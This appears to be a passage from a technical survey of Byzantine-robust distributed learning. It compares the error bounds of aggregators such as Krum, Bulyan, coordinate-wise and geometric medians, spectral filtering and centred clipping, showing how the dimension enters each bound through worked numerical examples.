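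| Lower bound | σ√(d/(nm)) | 0.32 | 1/2 |

The basic threshold contains the product d · log(d/δ), where δ is the failure probability. The grid turns this product into the d² in the bound, as it does for the coordinate-wise median. The lower threshold instead contains the sum d log d + log(1/δ).

For the lower threshold, the paper's table of rates has the error shrinking like 1/√n, but equations (9) and (10) in Theorem 3.1 omit that factor, so the bound they give does not shrink as each machine gets more data. The table is right, because each machine sends the average of its n points, and the covariance of an honest vector is therefore at most σ²/n. The definitions of the thresholds and a lemma in the appendix also include the factor.

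Theorem 3.1 also covers an estimator based on a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. Its sampling term contains (d/m)^(1/4) instead of (d/m)^(1/2), which is worse when there are more machines than parameters.

Theorem 3.2 removes the log d by averaging in random buckets. The server divides the machines at random into

k = 2αm + log(1/δ)

buckets, averages the vectors in each, and filters the k averages. As with the batches used for the geometric median, more than half of the buckets are honest. The variance of an honest bucket's average in any direction is at most kσ²/N. Allowing for the inflation from having only k vectors in d dimensions, the threshold is of order (d + k)σ²/N. The fraction of corrupted buckets no longer shrinks with α, so the filter's error is of the order of the square root of that threshold. Inserting k gives

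σ√(2α/n + (d + log(1/δ))/N).

The grid turns d + log(1/δ) into about d log(1 + nmDL).

The grid seems to add a condition that the theorem does not state. Replacing log(1/δ) with d log(1 + nmDL) also raises the number of buckets, to about 115,000 in the running example, which has only a hundred machines. For losses that need a grid, the guarantee therefore appears to apply only when m exceeds d by more than a factor of log(1 + nmDL). As with the median, mean estimation doesn't need a grid.

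Su and Xu's final error has no factor log(1 + nmDL), because they apply the grid only to the part of the noise that disappears at w*. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether this logarithm can be avoided. Su and Xu's result shows that it can, at least for strongly convex losses with light-tailed gradients and enough data.

### Breakdown points and unknown noise levels

The *breakdown point* of a method is the fraction of Byzantine machines at which its error can become unbounded. No method can have a breakdown point above one half. The basic filter reaches this limit because its bound contains a factor of 1/(1 − 2α), which is finite for every α below one half. Versions of the filter with better sampling terms have bounds that contain 1/(1 − Cα) instead, where C is an unspecified constant. Their breakdown points are unknown, and Zhu and colleagues say it is an open problem whether an efficient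 method can achieve both the optimal rate and the best breakdown point.

Zhu and colleagues' thresholds also depend on σ, which is usually unknown. In regression, the gradient noise grows with the distance from w*, so setting the right threshold in every round would require knowing that distance. If the threshold is too high, the adversary can hide a larger shift, and if it is too low, the filter discards honest vectors.

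Several methods do not need σ as an input. Su and Xu show that their filter can continue until another pass would leave too few vectors, where the limit is about 84 out of 100 when α = 0.1. The *covariance-bound agnostic filter* in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025) reduces weights until their sum falls below (1 − 2α)m, then returns the weighted average from the pass with the smallest top variance. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) gives its guarantee in terms of the spectral norm, with a factor of order α/(1 − 2α), and notes that this can improve on the usual definition of a robust aggregator by a factor of √d when the noise is nearly equal in all directions. The method in *Communication-efficient distributed eigenspace estimation with arbitrary node failures* (2022) runs the filter with a series of thresholds, each double the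 previous one, and its error is within a constant factor of the error for the best threshold.

All of these methods can handle an unknown σ for a single set of vectors, but they still need an upper bound on the number of Byzantine machines. Su and Xu write that an efficient method without this requirement would be highly desirable.

### Gaussian data and the Tukey median

For Gaussian data, the lower bound on the corruption term is ασ/√n, smaller than the filter's σ√(α/n) by a factor of √α. Chen, Gao and Ren showed that the Tukey median reaches this bound if computing time doesn't matter. The Tukey median is the point with the greatest *depth*, where a point's depth is the smallest fraction of the vectors on one side of any hyperplane through it.

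A short calculation shows why its error does not grow with d. With very many machines, every hyperplane through the true mean has half of the honest vectors on each side, so the true mean has a depth of at least (1 − α)/2. Now take a point at a distance of s · σ/√n from the mean. The hyperplane through it that faces the mean has only a fraction Φ(−s) of the honest vectors on its far side, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The Byzantine machines can add at most α to this. For the point to be the deepest, we need

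(1 − α)Φ(−s) + α ≥ (1 − α)/2.

At α = 0.1, this means s ≤ 0.28, so the error is at most 0.009 in the running example's units, in any number of dimensions. The unavoidable error is 0.0044. The calculation gives no bound when α is one third or more.

Computing the Tukey median is NP-hard in general. Diakonikolas and Kane describe an alternative with the same rate. It takes the ordinary median along each of many directions, then finds a point consistent with all of those medians. The number of directions is exponential in d, and even 2^d would be about 10^3010 in the running example.

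An efficient filter can come close if the server knows the covariance of the honest vectors, because it can then react to a small excess of variance instead of waiting for it to double. The limit comes from the tails. An adversary that replaces the most extreme fraction α of the honest vectors in some direction lowers the variance there by about α log(1/α) times its normal value, and can then add the same amount back with false vectors. By the variance argument, an excess of that size hides a shift of order

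(σ/√n) · α√log(1/α).

Diakonikolas and Kane report that filtering achieves this rate when m is at least of order d/α², which is a million machines in the running example. The extra factor √log(1/α) is 1.5 at α = 0.1 and 2.1 at α = 0.01.

An efficient method can remove even this factor if the adversary can only add false vectors, as when it controls a set of machines chosen before the data are drawn. For this case, Diakonikolas and Kane cite a polynomial-time method that reaches the optimal order. It filters while many directions have excess variance, and then searches exhaustively over the few that remain. If the adversary can choose which machines to corrupt after seeing the data, no statistical-query algorithm can improve on α√log(1/α) in polynomial time. Such algorithms use the data only through approximate averages.

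## Analyses that assume fresh gradients, where the dimension is hidden in the variance

Many papers on Byzantine robustness state error bounds that do not contain the dimension d. Most come from stochastic optimization, where honest machines draw new data in every round, and they measure the noise in a gradient by its expected squared length. If the noise has variance σ² in every coordinate, its expected squared length is dσ², so the bounds still depend on the dimension. In some of these papers, the error also goes to zero as training continues, which seems to contradict the lower bounds for fixed data.

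### The noise model

In round t, each honest machine draws a data point, or a small batch, independently of everything that came before. It computes a gradient gᵢ at the current parameters wₜ. The standard assumptions are

E[gᵢ | wₜ] = ∇F(wₜ) and E‖gᵢ − ∇F(wₜ)‖² ≤ V².

Most papers call the bound on the right σ², but this quantity bounds the trace of the covariance, so it is the V² of earlier sections. In the running example (d = 10,000, m = 100, n = 1,000, α = 0.1, σ = 1), V is 100 for a single data point and 3.2 for an average of 1,000 points.

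One of the first papers in this tradition did write the dimension out. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, introduced an aggregator called Krum. With q = αm Byzantine machines, Krum adds up the squared distances from each vector to its m − q − 2 nearest neighbours and returns the vector with the smallest sum. Let s be the standard deviation of an honest machine's gradient in one coordinate. Krum's output then points, on average, in roughly the right direction as long as

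η · s√d < ‖∇F(w)‖, where η² = 2(m − q + (q(m − q − 2) + q²(m − q − 1))/(m − 2q − 2)).

In the running example, η is about 21 and s√d is 3.2, so the guarantee holds only while the true gradient's norm is at least 66. Blanchard and colleagues suggest larger batches, which reduce s, but the batch size has to grow in proportion to d to keep the condition from getting stricter.

Much of the 66 comes from a loose η, but Krum's error does grow as √d. Krum returns one of the vectors it received, so its error is about 3.2 even when every machine is honest, ten times the error of the plain average.

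### Bulyan and the distance between honest gradients

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) proposed Bulyan to deal with a weakness of rules like Krum. These rules use only distances, so an attacker can put a Byzantine vector's whole permitted displacement, 3.2 in the running example, into one coordinate. Bulyan first applies Krum repeatedly to select a subset of the vectors. Then, in each coordinate, it averages the values closest to the subset's median.

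This limits the shift in any one coordinate to the order of the total noise divided by √d, or about 0.03 in the running example. That helps against an attack on a few coordinates, but the bound still allows a shift of that size in all 10,000 coordinates at once, which again gives a total shift of 3.2 in Euclidean norm.

The claim that Bulyan's error is dimension-free depends on how one describes the noise. Zhu and colleagues point out that Bulyan's analysis bounds the expected distance between two honest gradients by a constant, while Krum's analysis allows that distance to grow like √d. If the constant also grows like √d, both errors are of the same order. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) likewise gives the two aggregators the same condition on the ratio of noise to gradient length.

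When noise is equal in every direction, assuming that the distance between honest vectors stays constant as d grows is a strong assumption, because in effect it makes n grow in proportion to d. Two honest vectors in the running example are about 4.5 apart. With a single parameter they would be about 0.045 apart, and keeping them that close with 10,000 parameters would take ten million data points per machine instead of a thousand.

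### Why the server needs history

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, study smooth, non-convex losses under the fresh-gradient model. They require an aggregator's squared distance from the honest average to be at most cα times the expected squared distance between two honest vectors, for some constant c. For independent gradients this bound equals 2cαV², so the permitted error is of order V√α, or σ√(αd) when the noise is spread evenly across coordinates.

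They also prove that no aggregator can improve on this order for every distribution with the same total spread. Like the earlier lower bound for a bounded trace, this result does not show that the √d is unavoidable when the noise is equally large in every direction.

Their own aggregator is *centred clipping*. It starts from a guess v, shortens every difference xᵢ − v that is longer than a radius τ to length τ, and moves v by the average of the results. Each Byzantine vector can therefore move v by at most τ/m in one step. But if every difference is longer than τ, all are shortened to the same length, and repeating the step leads to the geometric median. The attack on the geometric median therefore works here too. It shifts the result by 0.35 in the running example, while the published guarantee, with c = 4,000, allows an error of 89.

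Extra rounds don't help a server that looks only at the current round's vectors. For strongly convex losses, Karimireddy and colleagues show that the excess loss of any such method can stay at order αV²/λ however long it runs. The Byzantine machines hide a small displacement within the honest noise and repeat it in the same direction every round. The honest noise averages out over time, and the displacement accumulates. (The theorem requires αm to be at least 4(1 + log T), where T is the number of rounds. With ten Byzantine machines that covers only four rounds, but with a hundred it covers any practical number.)

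Measured as distance from w*, this floor is of order V√α/λ. It is the earlier trace-based floor V√(α/n)/λ with n = 1, because each message is computed from one data point. For λ = 1 and the noise level of the running example, the floor is 32, compared with 1.0 when each machine averages 1,000 points before replying.

The remedy is *worker momentum*. Each honest machine sends a running average of its gradients, which it updates by

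uᵢ ← (1 − β)gᵢ + βuᵢ.

This average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) gradients and reduces the variance among honest machines by about that factor, so an adversary's displacement must be smaller to stay hidden. It works only if the same machines remain Byzantine throughout. If the adversary can take over a different set in every round, the error floor applies to all methods. Su and Xu could allow the set to change because their honest machines recompute each gradient from all n of their points.

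Averaging over time also reduces the bias that skewed noise causes in medians. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of a variable with density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1, which has mean 1.5 and median 1.26. If each message is computed from one data point, the coordinate-wise median is off by 0.24 in each coordinate, even with infinitely many honest machines. With 10,000 such coordinates, the Euclidean error is 24.

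### Why the vanishing error does not contradict the fixed-data floor

With momentum and a suitable aggregator, the squared length of the true gradient, averaged over T rounds, is at most of order

V√((1/m + α)/T).

This leaves out constants, including the smoothness L and the starting loss. The bound goes to zero as T grows, even though α stays the same, whereas the fixed-data lower bound of σ√(α/n) holds for any number of rounds.

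Zhu and colleagues explain the difference in an appendix. After T rounds with one new point per round, each honest machine has used T data points, so T roughly replaces n. The fixed-data floor becomes σ√(α/T), which also goes to zero. Fresh draws also make the new noise independent of the current parameters, so the proof doesn't need uniform convergence and avoids the extra √d that a grid can add to the sampling term.

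For non-convex losses, increasing the number of rounds T reduces the error more slowly than increasing the number of data points n. The bound on the squared gradient falls like T^(−1/2), so the gradient's length falls only like T^(−1/4). Halving that length therefore takes sixteen times as many rounds, while halving the fixed-data floor takes four times as many points. Extra rounds help less because the parameters keep moving, which makes old gradients out of date, so the theorem's choice of β averages only about √T of them. Correcting for this movement improves the rate for the squared gradient from T^(−1/2) to T^(−2/3).

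There is also more dimension in the theorem than the short formula suggests. The full bound multiplies the quantity under the root by

10L(F(w₀) − F*) + 3cαV²,

where F* is the smallest possible loss. The short formula treats this as a constant, but for even noise the second part is 3cαdσ². Once it dominates, the bound on the squared gradient grows like d instead of √d. With the noise of the running example, one point per round and T = 1,000, the short formula gives a gradient length of about 1. Keeping αV², with all other constants set to one, gives about 6. The term seems to come from the first round, before momentum has averaged anything, so a larger first batch should reduce it.

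### Counting gradient queries

In *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) ask how many fresh gradients it takes to reduce the gradient's length to ε. They describe an aggregator by a robustness coefficient, written κ here. The squared distance between the aggregator's output and the honest average is at most κ times the mean squared distance of the honest vectors from that average.

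When all machines draw from the same population and the loss is strongly convex, the number of queries must be at least of order

κV²/ε² + V²/((1 − α)mε²) + √(L/λ) · log(λ‖w₀ − w*‖/ε).

In one query, every honest machine computes one gradient, so the number of queries is also the number of data points per machine. We can therefore call it n and solve for ε. The last term only concerns the starting distance. For even noise, V = σ√d and the first two terms give

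σ√(κd/n) + σ√(d/((1 − α)nm)).

The second part is the sampling term at its usual size. The first is a corruption term with an extra √d.

In the running example, reducing the sampling part of the error to 0.32 takes about 1,100 points per machine. Reducing the corruption part to 0.32 takes 12,500, even with κ = 0.125, the smallest coefficient possible when α = 0.1. By contrast, the universal lower bound for bounded covariance, σ√(α/n), is 0.32 with a single point per machine.

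This does not prove that 12,500 points are necessary. The lower bound assumes the worst aggregator with a given κ, and a particular aggregator may do better. The proof for strongly convex losses uses a one-dimensional problem, where V and σ are the same. The proof for non-convex losses uses many dimensions arranged in a chain, and each noisy gradient reveals the next coordinate only with a probability of order ε²/V². The noise affects only one coordinate at a time, so the trace of its covariance again equals the spectral norm.

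Alongside the lower bounds, Shi and colleagues give methods that combine Nesterov's acceleration, a standard way to speed up gradient descent, with averaging over batches. For strongly convex losses, the method restarts repeatedly and doubles the batch each time, so the last stage uses about half of all the data. The total number of queries can therefore stand in for n here, unlike with momentum.

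For non-convex losses, the upper and lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors. For strongly convex losses, they match only if L/λ is treated as a constant, although the paper calls the match exact. The noise terms in the upper bound have an extra factor of (L/λ)^(3/2), which is about 32 when L/λ = 10.

### Error from differences between the machines' data

Hospitals treat different patients, so their data come from different populations. Let Fᵢ be the loss for machine i's population, and F now the average of these losses over the honest machines. Shi and colleagues assume that the mean of ‖∇Fᵢ(w) − ∇F(w)‖² over the honest machines is at most ζ². They show that an error of order √κ · ζ remains however many samples the machines draw. Their upper bound has the same order for non-convex losses and an extra factor of √(L/λ) for strongly convex ones.

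A one-dimensional example shows where this error comes from. Suppose a fraction α of the machines send 1 and the rest send 0. If the machines sending 1 are Byzantine, the honest ones agree perfectly, and the server has to return 0. But the Byzantine machines may be among those sending 0. The honest average is then α/(1 − α), so returning 0 gives a squared error of α²/(1 − α)². The variance of the honest values is α(1 − 2α)/(1 − α)², and dividing the first by the second gives

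κ ≥ α/(1 − 2α).

More data cannot settle which case is true, because an honest machine with an unusual population would keep sending 1.

Like V, ζ adds up the spread across all the coordinates. If the machines' true means differ with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of 10,000 coordinates, then ζ is 1, and √κ · ζ is 0.35 for κ = 0.125. The variance argument behind spectral filtering works whatever causes the spread. If the differences are equally large in every direction and there are many more machines than parameters, it limits the shift to about 0.005 (with C = 2).

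Fixed datasets produce the same kind of error, even when all machines draw their data from the same population. If a machine repeatedly samples from its own n points, its gradients are unbiased for the loss on those points, and this loss differs from machine to machine. In the running example, the squared size of these differences is dσ²/n = 10, and adding the differing means above brings ζ² to about 11. With 100,000 points per machine, the part due to sampling falls to 0.1, while the part due to different populations stays at 1.

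When the machines reuse their data, an error of order σ√(κd/n) remains no matter how many rounds they run. This is the corruption term from the fixed-data analysis multiplied by √d.

### Robustness coefficients without a d

Papers in this tradition often compare aggregators by κ. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) lists the values below, which also appear in the paper by Shi and colleagues. The last two columns apply these values to the running example and compare the results with the shifts calculated earlier for Gaussian noise.

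| Aggregator | Published κ | κ at α = 0.1 | Resulting error bound | Shift under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 6(1 − α)/(1 − 2α) | 6.75 | 8.2 | not calculated |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(1 − α)²/(1 − 2α)² | 5.06 | 7.1 | 0.44 |
| Geometric median | 4(1 − α)²/(1 − 2α)² | 5.06 | 7.1 | 0.35 |
| Trimmed mean | 6α(1 − α)/(1 − 2α)² | 0.84 | 2.9 | 0.67 |
| Smallest possible | α/(1 − 2α) | 0.125 | 1.1 | not applicable |

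None of the formulas contains d, because κ is a ratio of two squared distances, both summed over all coordinates. The trimmed mean has a much better coefficient in the bounds than either median, but the attacks shift it the most.

Even the best possible coefficient gives a bound of 1.1, three times the shift of the geometric median. The bound is this loose because the coefficient must hold for every arrangement of the honest vectors, including the one-dimensional example above, and Gaussian noise in 10,000 dimensions is far from that worst case. Spectral filtering cannot have a coefficient below α/(1 − 2α) either, so a comparison by κ does not show its main advantage.

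These analyses establish how the error depends on T, m and α for a given V and ζ. Finding the dependence on d requires a separate calculation of how V and ζ grow with d. Sometimes they don't grow. In the earlier example with rapidly shrinking variances, V never exceeds 1.29 for a single data point, and with a common population the bounds don't depend on d.

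## Results when the problem has structure or the server has extra information

The √d in the sampling term is unavoidable only if the noise is equal in every direction, nothing is known about w* in advance, and the error is a Euclidean distance. Changing any of these assumptions can make this term smaller. A small clean dataset at the server lets training work even when most workers are Byzantine, but does not remove the sampling term. Very short or privatised messages introduce an unavoidable √d into the corruption term.

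### Uneven noise

When the noise is uneven, the sampling floor is √(trace(Σ)/N). In the running example (d = 10,000, m = 100, n = 1,000, α = 0.1), variances of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on reduce the floor from 0.32 to 0.004.

A robust method can attain this floor. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, construct an estimator whose error, with probability at least 1 − δ, is at most a constant times

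√(trace(Σ)/N) + √(‖Σ‖ log(1/δ)/N) + √(α‖Σ‖/n).

The error bound assumes only that the covariance exists, and it allows the adversary to inspect all the vectors before choosing which to change. Its first two terms have the same form as the error of a plain average of honest Gaussian data. Corruption adds only the third term, which depends on the variance in the noisiest direction and matches the lower bound for bounded covariance.

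In every direction, the estimator uses half of the vectors to set cut-off values, then averages the other half after pulling extreme values in to the cut-offs. Each direction then gives a slab of space that should contain the mean, and the estimate is any point that lies in all of the slabs. Computing it takes time exponential in d. The constants are also large, so the construction as written needs about 15,000 machines for a failure probability of 0.1, and α can be at most one tenth. Lugosi and Mendelson report that an estimator by Stanislav Minsker has a bound of the same form, but the server must know the trace and the spectral norm up to a constant factor.

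Simple aggregators also do much better when the noise is uneven. The attack on the coordinate-wise median shifts each coordinate in proportion to its standard deviation, so the total shift is 0.14√(trace(Σ)/n) at α = 0.1, while the unavoidable error is 0.14√(‖Σ‖/n). The ratio of the two is the square root of the *effective rank*, trace(Σ)/‖Σ‖.

| Variances in the 10,000 directions | Effective rank | Sampling term | Unavoidable corruption error | Shift of the coordinate-wise median |
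|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 10,000 | 0.32 | 0.0044 | 0.44 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, … | 9.8 | 0.010 | 0.0044 | 0.014 |
| 1, 1/4, 1/9, … | 1.6 | 0.004 | 0.0044 | 0.006 |

In the last row, the median's error is less than a third larger than that of the best possible method, even though d is 10,000. Low effective rank also helps spectral filtering. When a hundred honest vectors have an effective rank of 1.6, their largest sample variance is close to the true value of 0.001, compared with 0.12 when the noise is equal in every direction. The server can therefore set a much lower threshold, which reduces the shift the adversary can hide from 0.12 to about 0.015.

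For the geometric median of batch means, Minsker and Strawn (2023), in *The Geometric Median and Applications to Robust Mean Estimation*, improve the trace-based guarantee for honest but heavy-tailed data. The older bound was a constant times √(trace(Σ)t/N), with a failure probability of e^(−t). With k batches, theirs is of order

√(trace(Σ)/N) + √(‖Σ‖k/N),

with a failure probability of e^(−√k). For equal noise and a failure probability of about one in a thousand, the older formula gives 0.84 in the running example and the new one 0.34, leaving out constants. The new bound requires a distribution with a density and some further regularity, and it does not cover Byzantine machines.

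All of these results are for estimating a single mean. For a general loss trained on reused data, the usual grid argument requires log(1/δ) to be about d times a logarithm. The second term of Lugosi and Mendelson's bound then becomes √(d‖Σ‖/N) up to logarithms, so it depends on d however uneven the noise is.

### Sparse parameters

Now suppose the noise is equal again, but only s of the d coordinates of μ are non-zero, and the server doesn't know which ones. It can still use *soft thresholding*, which moves every coordinate of the average towards zero by λ and sets any coordinate that would cross zero to zero.

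With Gaussian noise, the largest error among d coordinates is usually at most about σ√(2 log d/N). Taking this as λ removes nearly all the noise in the zero coordinates. Each non-zero coordinate is then off by about λ plus its own noise, and the total error is about

σ√(s(2 log d + 1)/N).

So s log d replaces d. In the running example with s = 100, λ is 0.0136 and the error is 0.14 instead of 0.32. With s = 10, the error is 0.04. The packing argument for the lower bound changes in the same way, because there are (d choose s) possible sets of non-zero coordinates and the logarithm of that number is roughly s log(d/s), far smaller than d.

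Thresholding also limits what Byzantine machines can do. They can shift the coordinate-wise median by at most about 0.0044 in each coordinate, so the server raises λ by that amount. The zero coordinates stay at zero, and only the s others contribute to the error:

| Coordinate-wise median under attack, s = 100 | Error |
|---|---|
| Without thresholding | 0.60 |
| With thresholding | 0.26 |
| Part of the 0.26 caused by corruption | 0.09 |

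The corruption term is now of order ασ√(s/n). A factor of √s remains, because the median still ignores directions that combine several coordinates.

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression*, prove a guarantee for a sparse method of this kind. Composite quantile regression fits several quantiles of the response at once instead of its mean, which makes it less sensitive to heavy-tailed noise. In each round, an honest machine computes a gradient, multiplies it by an approximate inverse of its local curvature, updates its parameters with the result, and sends them to the server. The server takes the trimmed mean of each coordinate and applies soft thresholding.

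The curvature correction matters because honest machines may have different kinds of data. Suppose there is one parameter, the current estimate is off by e, and two honest machines have curvatures a₁ and a₂. Their gradients are about a₁e and a₂e. If one Byzantine machine sends a number between these, trimming one value from each end removes both honest gradients and keeps the false one, which can differ from the honest average by up to about |a₁ − a₂||e|/2. After the correction, both honest messages are close to the true parameter, so a false message between them does little harm.

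Under Wu and Shi's conditions, the error contracts from round to round until it reaches a floor, and the method identifies the non-zero coordinates correctly if they are large enough. The conditions are demanding:

- All honest machines share the same sparse slope, though their intercepts, features and noise may differ.
- The server knows an upper bound on α that is below one half.
- Training starts from a sparse estimate close to the truth.
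- The local gradients and curvature estimates are accurate throughout a neighbourhood of the truth.

The shared slope is necessary for the server to recover an average over the honest machines. If three machines report slopes of −a, 0 and a, and one of them is Byzantine, the average of the two honest slopes could be −a/2 or a/2. The server cannot determine which, even if the honest reports are exact.

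### Excess loss instead of parameter error

Often only the quality of the predictions matters, so the natural measure is the *excess loss* F(w) − F(w*). For mean estimation with the loss ½‖w − z‖², it equals ½‖w − w*‖², so both error terms are squared. The sampling term becomes σ²d/(2N), or 0.05 in the running example. The attack adds 0.10 when the server uses the coordinate-wise median, while the unavoidable minimum is 0.00001. The median's attack term is therefore larger than the minimum by a factor of d, instead of √d.

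The squared rate still holds when some machines are Byzantine. For any L-smooth loss, the excess loss is at most L/2 times the squared distance to w*, so Su and Xu's guarantee gives an excess loss of order α/n + d/N under their conditions.

Data that varies more in some directions than in others does not necessarily reduce the error's dependence on dimension. In linear regression with N much larger than d, ordinary least squares has an excess loss of about σ²d/(2N) whatever the covariance of the features, because the directions that are harder to estimate matter less for predictions, and the two effects cancel.

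There are also excess-loss bounds with no d in them, for convex losses whose gradients have length at most G. Let R be the distance from the starting point to w*, and let honest machines run stochastic gradient descent, using each of the N data points once. Expanding the squared distance after one step gives

‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖² = ‖wₜ − w*‖² − 2η⟨gₜ, wₜ − w*⟩ + η²‖gₜ‖².

By convexity, the expected inner product is at least the expected excess loss at wₜ. Summing over all steps bounds the average excess loss by R²/(2ηN) + ηG²/2. With the best step size, this bound is GR/√N.

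The bound can still depend on the dimension through G or R. G² is at least the trace of the gradient noise covariance, so with noise like that of the running example, G is at least 100 and the bound is at least 0.32R. In logistic regression with feature vectors of length at most 1, G is at most 1 and the bound is 0.003R. But if those features are spread evenly over 10,000 directions, a parameter vector needs a length of about 100 to make confident predictions, and the bound is again about 0.3. The bound is useful when a short parameter vector predicts well, which is also a kind of structure.

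For smooth convex losses, dimension-free bounds can survive Byzantine machines. Yin and colleagues bound the excess loss by about 16RΔ, where Δ is the aggregation error. Since the trace is at most G², an aggregator with Lugosi and Mendelson's guarantee would have an excess loss of order

GR(1/√N + √(α/n)),

apart from the confidence term. This holds if each round uses fresh data, with N and n counting the data in one round. With reused data, the grid argument can again add a factor of √d to the sampling part.

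However, the adversary's effect is no longer squared. An example is the loss −wz for a single parameter w between −R and R, where every z is +G or −G. The best choice is w = R if the mean of z is positive and w = −R if it is negative. With α = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the adversary can make means of about +0.0044G and −0.0044G indistinguishable, so any choice of w has excess loss of at least 0.0044GR in one of the two cases. Without strong convexity, the corruption floor for excess loss is therefore of order αGR/√n.

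### A clean dataset at the server

Let h = 1 − α be the honest fraction. If h is below one half, the adversary can arrange the vectors in about 1/h equally large clusters, only one of them honest, and the server cannot tell which one it is. A few data points that the server knows are clean can be enough to identify the honest cluster.

Earlier methods compare each machine's gradient with the gradient on the clean data. One of them, Zeno, keeps the gradients that score best. The clean gradient has an error of σ√(d/N₀), where N₀ is the number of clean points, so it is a poor reference when there are few clean points and many parameters.

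Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, use the clean data only where the machines are unreliable. An earlier version with the same title, by Zhao and Wan (2023), contains the same algorithm. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It computes the covariance of the received vectors and its p largest variances.
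2. If all p exceed a threshold, it removes vectors at random, favouring those that lie far out in these p directions, and returns to the first step.
3. Otherwise it stops, takes the p components of the gradient in these directions from the clean data, and takes the other d − p components from the average of the remaining vectors.

When most workers are Byzantine, a filter cannot reduce the variance in every direction, but about 1/h clusters can differ in only about 1/h directions. The server therefore needs the clean data to estimate only p numbers, one for each of these directions, instead of d, and the error is σ√(p/N₀).

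For machines corrupted at random, the theorem bounds the mean squared error by

3σ²p/N₀ + 15T/(2h),

plus a negligible term. Here p must exceed 8/h, and T is the threshold, which must exceed 32(σ²/n)(1 + 2d/(hm)). Inserting the smallest allowed threshold gives

3σ²p/N₀ + 240σ²/(hn) + 480σ²d/(h²N).

The last part is the sampling term, which still depends on d. Liu and colleagues remove √d from two other places, as the table shows for the running example with 80% of the machines Byzantine and 50 clean points.

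| Source of error, without constants | Zeno | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | σ√(d/(hN₀)) = 32 | σ/√(hN₀) = 0.32 |
| Data on each machine | σ√(d/(hn)) = 7 | σ/√(hn) = 0.07 |
| Data on all machines | no separate term | (σ/h)√(d/N) = 1.6 |

With at least d/h machines (50,000 in this example), the last entry falls to 0.07 and no longer exceeds the one above it, so Liu and colleagues leave it out of their final rate. With fewer machines, it can dominate. Including constants, their bound is 2.5 for 50,000 machines but 35 for a hundred, which is worse than the error of 14 from using the clean data alone. Zhao and Wan acknowledge that they have no satisfactory bound when d is much larger than m.

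Some term in d must remain, because even if the honest machines were known, the server would have only hN + N₀ usable data points. The paper's minimax lower bound contains 1/√(hn) and 1/√(hN₀) but no sampling term, so the optimality claim applies only when there are enough machines. If the adversary chooses its machines after seeing their data, 1/√(hn) becomes 1/(h√n) in both the upper and lower bounds.

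The guarantee is also less attractive when few machines are Byzantine, because its σ/√(hn) term does not go to zero with α. At α = 0.1, that term is 0.033, compared with 0.01 for spectral filtering's σ√(α/n).

The adversary must not know the clean data. Zhao and Wan show why with a simple attack in which half of the machines reflect their vectors through the clean average, leaving two clusters at equal distances from it. They therefore use the clean data only in the last step, so that the choice of the p directions is independent of the clean data's errors.

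This independence is hard to maintain over many rounds. The server broadcasts wₜ and wₜ₊₁, so anyone who knows the step size can work out the gradient estimate it used. In mean estimation, this reveals the clean average in the p chosen directions. The Byzantine machines can make up to p − 1 directions of their choice stand out in each round, so with p = 41 they could learn the entire clean average in about 250 rounds. They could then create a large variance along the direction of the clean average's error. The server would take that component from the clean data, and its error would again be the full σ√(d/N₀). Using new clean data in every round would prevent this, but requires many more clean points.

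The experiments do not include such an attack. Liu and colleagues train a linear regression on 500 machines with 100 points each, plus 50 clean points at the server. The Byzantine machines either send random noise or reverse the sign of their gradients. When 80% of the machines are Byzantine, the new method performs about as well as Zeno and distance-based filtering at d = 20, better at d = 50, and clearly better at d = 100. When 20% are Byzantine, it performs about as well as they do or better. In Zhao and Wan's version, with 70% of the machines Byzantine and sending random noise, the older methods do not converge to a reasonable solution once d reaches 100.

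These experiments use p = 5 and p = 2, although the theorem requires p to exceed 40 and 10, respectively. Sign reversal moves vectors mainly along one direction, that of the gradient, so a small p can be enough to defend against it. Liu and colleagues also train a small neural network on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The network has about 25,000 parameters, 50 times the number of machines, and their method again does best overall, though its advantage is smaller when only 20% of the machines are Byzantine. The theory doesn't explain this result. The comparison includes only methods that use clean data, so it doesn't show whether clean data help more than a good filter when most machines are honest.

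### Very short or privatised messages

*Robust Testing and Estimation under Manipulation Attacks* (Acharya, Sun and Zhang, 2021) studies the case where honest machines can't send a full vector, as they could in the results so far. Each machine holds one data point with K possible values, and the server wants to learn the probability of each value. There are K − 1 free parameters, so K plays the role of d. The error is the total variation distance.

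They consider messages of b bits and messages with *local differential privacy*, where each machine adds enough randomness that changing its data point alters the probability of any message by a factor of at most e^ε. The table gives the minimax rates up to logarithmic factors, with values for K = 1,024, a hundred million machines and α = 0.01.

| Message | Sampling term | Value | Corruption term | Value |
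|---|---|---|---|---|
| The data point itself | √(K/m) | 0.003 | α | 0.01 |
| 4 bits | √(K²/(2ᵇm)) | 0.03 | α√(K/2ᵇ) | 0.08 |
| 1 bit | √(K²/(2ᵇm)) | 0.07 | α√(K/2ᵇ) | 0.23 |
| Private, ε = 1 | √(K²/(ε²m)) | 0.10 | α√K/ε | 0.32 |

An example with one-bit messages shows where the √K comes from. Suppose each machine reports whether its data point belongs to a random half of the K values. Now suppose the distribution moves a total variation distance t from uniform, making half of the values slightly more likely and the others slightly less. Most of these changes cancel within a random half, so the probability of a "yes" changes by only about t/√K. An adversary that can alter a fraction α of the answers can therefore hide a change in the distribution of about t = α√K.

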